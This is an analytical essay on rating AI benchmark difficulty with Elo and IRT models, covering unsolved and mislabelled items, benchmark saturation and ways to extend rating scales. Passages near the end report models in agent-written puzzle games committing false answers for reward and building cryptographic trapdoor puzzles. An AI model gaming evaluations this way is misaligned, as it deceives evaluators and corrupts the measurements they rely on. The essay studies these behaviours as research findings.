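*AGI-Elo* doesn't test this, but a rough calculation from its published method supports it. If 20 agents rated 2,000 all fail a question, and the prior uses the paper's starting values (a rating of 1,500 with a deviation of 350), the question's most probable rating is about 2,455, close to the published maximum. Doubling the starting deviation would raise that to about 2,670. If the agents' ratings stayed the same, the gap to mastery would grow by about 215 points, even though the agents' answers hadn't changed.

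The paper's conclusion that current models are well short of mastering their hardest cases doesn't depend on this. But the figure of 1,085 points shouldn't be read as a measured distance, or divided by a rate of progress to get a number of years.

### Agents that win every match

The same problem occurs in reverse when an agent never loses. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark for agents that learn the strategy game StarCraft II from recorded human games. Each new agent plays seven fixed opponents, and the researchers fit its Elo rating to the results. They warn that the rating is ill-defined if the agent wins or loses every match: “one could say Elo is infinite”. If an agent wins every match, the benchmark is saturated, and researchers have to add opponents to measure further progress.

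An agent that never fails, like a puzzle nobody solves, has a lower bound on its rating but no upper bound. For example, an agent that solves 20 out of 20 puzzles rated 1,500 is rated above 1,817 with 95% confidence, but could be any distance above it. An evaluator may therefore be unable to tell whether such an agent is rated higher than an unsolved puzzle until the agent attempts it.

### Hard puzzles and broken ones

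Every agent can also fail a puzzle because the answer key is wrong. Land and Bikel found an example in a test of school arithmetic. Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the question asks how many they eat in 30 days. The official answer is 150, but the correct answer is 240, which isn't among the options. If the models answer correctly or reject all the options, a rating based on results will rank this exercise among the hardest problems.

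Unanimous failure is especially suspicious on multiple-choice tests. If 20 agents guess blindly among four options on questions none of them can solve, all 20 will miss only about three questions in every 1,000. A higher rate suggests that the answer key is wrong or that the agents tend to choose the same wrong option. Elo's formula makes no allowance for guessing, so it rates the questions as extremely difficult in either case.

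To look for faulty questions, Land and Bikel fitted a model with four numbers per question:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

This is the two-parameter model with c and d added. c is the chance that a very weak model gives the official answer, and d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong one does. For a sound question, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each question once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, then compared the fits. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models tend to move away from the official answer, which suggests the answer is wrong.

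They applied this to about 19,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 questions with the strongest signal, 95% were mislabelled, leaving aside questions with more than one defensible answer. Another language model, GPT-5.4, did most of the judging, so errors it shares with the tested models could have gone unnoticed.

The method needs some variation in the results, so it can't be used on questions that every model fails. Land and Bikel removed 27 of these before fitting and inspected them by hand. Twenty-two had a wrong label, five were matters of taste, and none was simply hard. But most of the 27 came from tests in which a model picks the better of two replies, where it is easy to label the wrong reply as better, so we shouldn't expect the same proportions among research-level mathematics problems.

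The method can also flag a question whose answer key is correct. It flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that independent experts had checked. Land and Bikel think stronger models may have converged on a plausible wrong option, but they acknowledge that results alone can't distinguish this from a wrong key. Someone who knows the subject has to read the question to find out which happened.

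A model that is marked correct on broken puzzles may also get credit it doesn't deserve. One model agreed with the official answers on 78% of the detected mislabels, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the labels in training, though Land and Bikel can't confirm this. Elo would raise that model's rating most for these answers, because the questions have high ratings.

Broken puzzles have affected major benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the collection of 500 software bugs. The auditors chose tasks that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those tasks make up a sixth of the whole benchmark and are concentrated among the ones that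 would get the highest difficulty ratings. The difficulties that Liu and colleagues inferred for this benchmark may therefore partly reflect faulty tests. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would make those problems look easier than they are.

In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier, Tier 4, went from 50 problems to 43.

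### Two benchmarks that left the floor

FrontierMath's Tier 4 is also a test of how well low scores predict future performance. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version and then solved the last problem no AI system had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

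The corrections explain little of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had errors that made them impossible to get right, the best system at launch, which solved 5% of all the problems, would have solved about 9% of the error-free ones, so nearly all the improvement would remain.

ARC-AGI-3, a collection of interactive puzzles, changed even faster. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released it with the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, whose April revision gives the best AI system a score of 0.5%. People can solve every environment in the collection. The foundation gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.2% in July, and in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* it reported 62.7% in September, using the standard harness that it recommends for comparisons. (A harness is the software that connects a model to the puzzles.)

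If we treat the score as a success rate, then in March an AI-only pool would have placed these puzzles about 920 points above the best agent. By September, the best agent was 90 points above the puzzles. The March ratings would have correctly described the AI systems' weakness, but they wouldn't have shown that the puzzles were hard for agents in general, since people could already solve them.

The date was hard to predict from the March score because both the difficulty and the slope were uncertain. Agents fail almost every attempt at a puzzle slightly above their level if its curve is steep, and they do the same on a puzzle far above their level if its curve is shallow. They will solve the first soon after they start to improve, but the second may take years.

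For example, suppose a forecaster had assumed that ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope on Epoch AI's index as the original ARC-AGI. Going from a score of 0.5% to 62.7% would then take about 28 index points, or two years at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year. It actually took about six months. To predict that, the forecaster would have had to assume a slope about four times as steep, and couldn't have inferred that slope from scores near zero.

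The July score would have helped considerably in predicting the September result. A straight line through the log-odds for March and July gives a predicted score between 60% and 68% on the day of that result, depending on the March starting date. The actual score fell within this range. This calculation was made with hindsight from three scores by three different models, so it doesn't establish a general rule, but it suggests that extrapolation becomes much more useful once scores on a benchmark have risen from near zero.

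Small choices also have large effects on ratings when scores are near 100%. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% with a different harness that used context-management features OpenAI designed. That difference is about 1,110 rating points, more than the best AI system had gained since March. If the higher score had been 99.5%, the difference would have been about 830 points.

The low scores on both benchmarks correctly showed what AI systems couldn't yet do, but they didn't indicate how soon systems would solve the puzzles. We should be careful about generalising from these two cases, because they attracted attention partly for being solved quickly. A fairer test would take every benchmark with scores near zero on a given date and count how many still had scores near zero a year later.

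### METR's ceiling

METR's time horizons have reached the opposite limit, because the strongest agents now complete most of its tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The next month, METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol gave readings of 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for the model. METR didn't consider the figures robust. The highest is about 25 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. For the agent in the earlier example, whose odds of success changed by 104 rating points with each doubling, that is a range of about 480 points.

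Broken tasks make this worse. METR explains that they would especially affect a horizon at 99% reliability, since even an agent that never makes a mistake can't reach 99% if more than one task in a hundred is impossible. If a strong agent fails two or three long tasks, an evaluator needs to know whether those tasks were broken, because the estimate may depend almost entirely on them.

### Canoes and the moon

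In *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, Adam Scholl writes that using progress on METR's simple tasks to predict when AI will transform the world is a bit like using Paleolithic canoeing records to predict when people will reach the moon. The commenter who proposed the ratings used the same comparison for puzzles far outside the tested set.

Scholl accepts that the order of achievements is somewhat predictable. People built canoes before spaceships, and an AI system that can't operate a cursor probably can't redesign itself either. But the order alone isn't enough to predict when each achievement will happen. That would require canoeing and spaceflight to lie on one continuum of skill, so that progress in the first was a known amount of progress towards the second. Scholl sees little reason to assume this. For ratings, it would mean extending the assumption that skill is one-dimensional to puzzles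 nobody has solved, where there are no successes to test it.

The best reply is the comparison with scaling laws, which are useful without such a theory. These laws relate a language model's prediction error to its size and training. Scholl had already conceded that odd proxies such as Raven's Matrices sometimes work. That test involves completing visual patterns, yet it predicts performance on very different tasks. He broadly agreed with the comparison but thought the evidence for scaling laws was stronger. He also doubted that scaling laws help much in predicting when particular abilities will arrive.

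Later results support the reply for tasks like METR's. In January 2026, a main author of the time-horizon paper wrote for METR that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its publication. The paper's seven-month doubling time predicted growth of about 2.4 times over that period, and the faster rate among 2024 models predicted about 3.8 times. Horizons therefore kept growing, but faster than either rate predicted. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a LessWrong post that had attacked such extrapolations, now has a 2026 note from its author saying “It looks like I was wrong!” But METR's author warned that many people overstate the precision of the horizons and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

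METR's tasks, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 all have outcomes that a computer can check, while Scholl's moon stands for achievements without such a test, such as inventing a better kind of AI. The events of 2026 are good evidence that a score near zero on a checkable puzzle doesn't mean success is many years away, but they are much weaker evidence about work that nobody yet knows how to turn into a puzzle.

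## Ways to extend the scale to harder puzzles

When every agent fails a puzzle, a record of wins and losses doesn't show whether any of them came close. Evaluators can learn more about the puzzle by looking for small signs of success or by relating it to easier puzzles.

### Finer outcomes than a win or a loss

The simplest way to extend the scale is to give the agent many attempts at each puzzle. An agent with a 1% chance of solving a puzzle will probably fail on its first attempt, but it should succeed about ten times in 1,000. Ten successes would place the puzzle about 800 points above the agent, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 110 points.

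Repeating attempts until an agent solves a much harder task quickly gets expensive. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) puts the average cost of running a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, or 70 cents to a dollar for each of its 500 tasks. At that price, an agent would need about 1,000 attempts and $700 to $1,000 for one success on a task 1,200 points above it. For a task 2,000 points above it, one success would cost $70,000 to $100,000. An agent that lacks a necessary technique may also fail every attempt for the same reason.

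Partial credit takes fewer attempts. In one standard version, the partial credit model, each point has its own difficulty:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ_k

Here P_k is the chance that an agent of ability θ ends with exactly k points, and δ_k is the difficulty of getting the k-th point after getting the previous one. Suppose 20 agents try a proof worth three points. Twelve get one point, five get two and nobody gets three. The model can then estimate the difficulty of the first two points, and separation affects only the third, whose best-fitting difficulty is infinite.

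An evaluator can extend the scale further by testing each step of a puzzle separately, starting the agent from a correct solution to the earlier steps. If the agent completes each of ten steps half the time, its chance of completing all ten in a row is 1 in 1,024, which puts the puzzle about 1,200 points above the agent. Twenty attempts per step, 200 in all, would give this estimate a 95% margin of error of about 240 points, even if the agent never completes the whole puzzle. But somebody must already know the solution in order to divide it into steps. The calculation also assumes that the agent would do as well continuing from its own work, which may contain errors or take a less convenient route.

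Some language models provide a finer measure still. A model that answers a multiple-choice question directly assigns a probability to each option, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* uses the probability of the right option in place of a win or loss. If that probability is q and the ratings predict a chance p, the answer contributes

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

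to the quantity that the fit maximises. This is the usual log-likelihood with a fraction where the 1 or 0 would be. Suppose 20 agents rated 1,500 all pick a wrong option, but each gives the right one a probability of 1%. The question's best-fitting rating is then about 2,300 instead of infinite.

Multiple-choice questions limit how far the scale can extend. An agent that doesn't know which of four options is right should assign each a probability of 25%, so every question beyond its knowledge will seem 191 points above it. If a plausible wrong option misleads the agent, it may assign the right one only 1%, and the question will seem much harder than one it knows nothing about.

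The method also assumes that a model's average probability for the right answer equals its average success rate. In simulations where this was true, adding models with probabilities improved the question estimates more efficiently than adding models with binary right-or-wrong answers. However, the researchers gave the probabilities less random variation than the binary answers and did not calibrate the difference on real systems. Adding the noisier binary answers to an already precise sample could make the estimates worse, because the fit weighted all observations equally. On real MMLU data from two leaderboards, the models' estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two evaluation procedures, so the assumption may not hold well in practice.

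These probabilities aren't available for many of the strongest agents. Some companies don't release them. Reasoning models also write a chain of thought before answering, so a model's chance of being right depends on all the chains it might have written. The evaluator can only estimate that chance by running the model many times, which using probabilities was meant to avoid.

### Linking easy puzzles to hard ones

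Makers of school tests have a similar problem when they want to track children's progress from third to eighth grade, because a third-grader would fail nearly every question on the eighth-grade test. They can give each grade its own test and repeat some of the questions on the next grade's test. The shared questions show how far apart neighbouring grades are, and adding up these gaps gives one scale for all the grades.

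Agents and puzzles can form a similar ladder. Suppose five agents of increasing ability each solve one puzzle half the time and the next harder one 10% of the time. Each agent's two puzzles are then 382 points apart, so the six puzzles span about 1,900 points. If each agent tries each of its puzzles 100 times, the ladder takes 1,000 attempts, and the 95% margin of error on the total span is about 300 points. Without the intermediate puzzles and agents, the weakest agent would need about 59,000 attempts on average to solve the hardest puzzle once.

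The strongest agent still has to solve the hardest puzzle sometimes, or the estimated gap between them would be infinite. Linking puzzles can therefore measure how far a weak agent is from a puzzle that only strong agents solve, but not how far any agent is from a puzzle that nobody solves. People could have served as the strongest agents for ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when AI systems solved almost none of it, provided that one scale fits both people and AI systems.

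Small errors can also add up along the ladder. Random errors partly cancel, but if the formula overstated every gap by 10%, the hardest puzzle's rating would be 190 points too high. Harder puzzles may also test different skills. Eighth-grade algebra requires more than skill at third-grade arithmetic, and a hard software task may test planning while an easy one tests knowledge of a programming language.

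Coding leaderboards often lack links because few agents appear on more than one. Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Ge and colleagues estimate separate abilities for the two parts and add them:

P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)

A language model that appears on two leaderboards can then link them, even if it had a different scaffold on each. This was tested by predicting results for combinations of models and scaffolds that were missing from the fitted data, although each model and scaffold appeared there separately. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions had an AUC of 0.930, where random guessing would score 0.5. Predicting from each task's average success rate gave 0.852, and a fit to all the results, including the ones to be predicted, gave 0.949.

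The success of these predictions doesn't show that the two abilities add. In a related test on the same benchmark, a rule that adds them scored 0.939, and a rule that uses only the larger scored 0.937. The two rules give different predictions of how much a better scaffold would help a strong model. Ge and colleagues also warn that the abilities may stop being independent as developers train more models together with specialised scaffolds.

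### Predicting difficulty from the puzzle itself

If no agent has solved a puzzle, an evaluator can still try to estimate its difficulty from what it involves. The main purpose of *Agent Psychometrics* is to predict a task's difficulty before any agent tries it. Ge and colleagues first estimated difficulties by fitting a Rasch model to agents' results, then looked for a linear formula that would reproduce those difficulties from features of the tasks. In one version, a language model graded each task on 15 features, such as the complexity of the repair and the specialist knowledge it required. Another version used embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes from the text of a task and its solution.

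The table gives the AUC of predictions based on the graded features. The "simple baseline" uses only past success rates, and the last column gives the AUC of a model fitted to all the results, including those it predicts.

| What the formula had to predict | Simple baseline | Graded features | Fitted to all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| New tasks in SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
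| New tasks in GSO | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| New tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| All of GSO | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

In the first four rows, the researchers chose the new tasks at random, so these were no harder on average than the tasks used for the fit. The last two rows are more relevant because the researchers fitted the formula without any tasks from the benchmark they tested it on. SWE-bench Pro is harder than SWE-bench Verified, and Ge and colleagues call GSO, which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, very challenging. But when they held out SWE-bench Pro or GSO, they kept the other in the data for the fit. So they tested the formula on hard tasks, but never after fitting it only to easier ones.

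AUC also can't reveal whether the formula rates a whole benchmark too high or too low, which is the error that matters most for extrapolation. If the formula rated every GSO task 500 points too low, all the predicted success rates would be too high, but their order, and therefore the AUC, wouldn't change. The scores show that the formula partly ranks GSO tasks by difficulty, but not that it correctly estimates how much harder GSO is than the other benchmarks.

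Unsolved puzzles may also lack one of the most useful features, an expert's solution. On GSO, the AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.77 when the graders could also see one. Benchmark designers usually have such a solution, but nobody has one for an open research problem. The choice of grader matters too. With the grades and embeddings combined, replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as the main grader lowered the AUC on GSO from 0.80 to 0.70.

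An evaluator could instead estimate a puzzle's difficulty from the time people need to solve it, using the line that Liu and colleagues fitted between human time and difficulty. That requires people who can solve the puzzle, and the relationship may not stay linear beyond the range tested.

Predictions are more dependable for deciding what to test within the range agents can already solve. One attempt at a puzzle gives information about an agent's ability in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of solving it. This is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 when p is 1%, so an attempt at the harder puzzle is about 25 times less informative. Adaptive testing therefore picks the most evenly matched task each time. Ge and colleagues started it with an ability predicted from the agent's model and scaffold, which had an average error of 0.79 logits, or about 137 points. Starting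 from a vague prior and choosing tasks at random took about ten tasks to reach the same accuracy. After roughly 40 tasks, the two methods were about equally accurate.

### Letting agents write the puzzles

In 1535, Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to a mathematics contest. Each gave a notary 30 problems for the other to solve within 50 days. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's problems, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. Two recent evaluations use the same idea to keep AI systems supplied with hard puzzles.

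*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) describes the first way, a duel between two language models. One model writes a short program that returns "true" only for certain inputs, and supplies an input that works. Its opponent then has to find one too. If the first model's own input fails, the opponent gets a point. If only the first model's input works, the first model gets a point, and if both inputs work, the turn is a draw. The models swap roles after each turn, and the one with more points after 14 turns wins.

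The first version had ten models. In the revised version, 18 models competed in 918 duels at a total cost of about $2,400. Henniger and Poesia fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the results, counting a draw as half a win for each side. The ratings correlated with scores on five established benchmarks, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.84.

These ratings cover only agents, because each puzzle has just one opponent and is not included as a player in the fit. Comparing the puzzles requires having other agents try them afterwards. In the first version, GPT-5 mini solved 83% of the 542 valid puzzles, and GPT-5.2, at its default reasoning setting, solved 47%.

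A model's rating also reflects how cautious it is as an author. In the revised version, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 70% of the valid puzzles it faced and defeated its opponents in only 2% of its turns as author. GPT-5.5 with low reasoning effort did better at both, with 89% and 10%, yet its rating was 739 against Haiku's 1,000. GPT-5.5 presumably lost many points by submitting puzzles it couldn't solve itself.

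In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closer to rating puzzles and agents against each other. They had 19 models write 30 mathematics problems each, and each model tried every problem except its own. After removing 11 faulty problems, they fitted a Rasch model to the remaining 10,062 results. A model's rating as a solver is its Rasch ability, and its rating as an author is the average difficulty of its problems. Its overall rating is the average of the two.

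GPT-5.4 was the best solver, with a rating of 2,268, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because it wrote the hardest problems. Even its problems had an average difficulty of only 1,624, well below the best solvers' abilities. Of all the valid problems, 39% were solved by every model that tried them, so most models have trouble writing problems that strong solvers can't solve.

Models can write harder problems when they work in more steps. Xu and colleagues compared three procedures using the four strongest problem-writing models. Solvers failed 5% of the time when a model wrote a problem in one step, 10% when it first wrote instructions for itself, and 25% when it also revised the problem to make it harder.

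Stronger models also seem to write harder problems. Xu and colleagues treated GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as newcomers and found that 28% of their problems went unsolved by at least one of the three best earlier solvers, compared with 8% of the other models' problems. The paper bases the 28% on 275 problems, but two models writing 30 each would have produced only 60, and it isn't clear where the rest came from.

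The 39% of problems that everyone solved also affect the author ratings. Their best-fitting difficulties would be minus infinity, so Xu and colleagues penalize extreme difficulties, which works like a prior. A weaker penalty would lower the ratings of these problems and of the authors who wrote many of them, even with the same results.

### Who decides which answer is right

When agents write the puzzles, an author can benefit from a puzzle whose official answer is wrong. *The Token Games* avoids this by running the author's program on each proposed solution. MathDuels uses a language model to check a problem when at least one solver's answer differs from the author's. The model removes ambiguous problems and can replace a wrong official answer.

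The verifier, GPT-5.4, was also a contestant. Xu and colleagues repeated the verification of 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, another contestant, and the two models agreed 97.5% of the time on whether to keep a problem. But GPT-5.4 removed so few problems that a verifier keeping all of them would have agreed with it about as often. The two models also agreed on the correct answer for 99.4% of the problems both kept, which is better evidence. Still, a problem too hard for every contestant may also be too hard for a verifier chosen from among them.

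An author can still use a trapdoor, a puzzle that is easy to make but very hard to solve, when a program checks the answers. For example, an author can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors. The author knows them because it chose them, while anyone else might need an impractical amount of computing. Such a puzzle is hard, so a high difficulty rating would be correct, but making it doesn't show that the author is good at mathematics.

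Some puzzle-writing models in *The Token Games* tried something similar. They chose a secret string and asked for an input with the same cryptographic fingerprint, a number that is easy to compute from the string but practically impossible to reverse. In one case, GPT-5.2 made up the digits of the fingerprint, so its own solution failed. A model that could run code would have computed the fingerprint correctly and produced a puzzle that was almost impossible for others to solve.

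SepaRank, another 2026 system, uses no judge and aims to keep authors from gaining by writing such puzzles. The author asks a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer. Each solver then states a probability that the answer is yes. The author's reward depends on the variance of these probabilities. If three of five solvers say 90% and two say 20%, the variance is 0.12, and if all five give the same probability, it is zero. Each solver loses the squared difference between its probability and the committed answer, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

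If the author asks whether the number it is thinking of is even, sensible solvers will all say 50%, because the answer depends on private information, and the author gains nothing. The same should happen with a question about the factors of a huge number. However, solvers will only say 50% if they recognise what they don't know. GPT-4o mini had an average loss of 0.388, while always saying 50% would have given a loss of 0.25.

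SepaRank was tested on 11 models in ten games of 20 rounds. The models' results correlated at 0.94 with their average benchmark scores, though the margins of error were wide. The models ranged from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, so even a crude test should have separated the strongest from the weakest.

The main fault appeared in games where authors wrote programs and committed to an answer for what each program would output. About 87% of the committed answers were correct, but false ones earned their authors 2.4 times as much reward as correct ones. A false answer can divide solvers who work out the program's real output from solvers who expect a trick. GPT-5.5 scored best overall and was the least honest author. In another set of games, solvers sometimes predicted an author's answer from that author's earlier habits. This takes a kind of intelligence, but it doesn't measure how hard the question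 is.

SepaRank also gives authors no reason to write puzzles beyond every solver's ability. If all the solvers know they can't answer, they all say 50%, just as they do when the question depends on private information. The designers suggest choosing strong solvers more often, which would encourage harder questions, but only ones on which those solvers still disagree.

### Which remedies raise the upper limit

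Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts raises the highest difficulty the scale can measure by about 400 points. Using a model's output probabilities, when they are available, can raise this limit at lower cost, as can testing each step of a known solution separately. These methods only work if agents have at least a small chance of completing the puzzle or its steps, so they can't rate a puzzle on which agents make no measurable progress.

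Partial credit by itself, adaptive testing and linking puzzles make the scale more accurate below the limit set by what the agents can solve. Agents that write puzzles can keep adding to that range as they improve, so an evaluation doesn't run out of useful questions. But the limit rises because the agents get better at solving puzzles, and the other agents' results still can't set an upper bound on the difficulty of a puzzle that only its author can solve.

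Predicting difficulty from features is the only one of these remedies that can give a finite rating to a puzzle on which no agent has shown any sign of success. That rating is a forecast, and evaluators could test the method by fitting it only to puzzles that agents had solved by a certain date, then checking its predictions for puzzles they first solved later.
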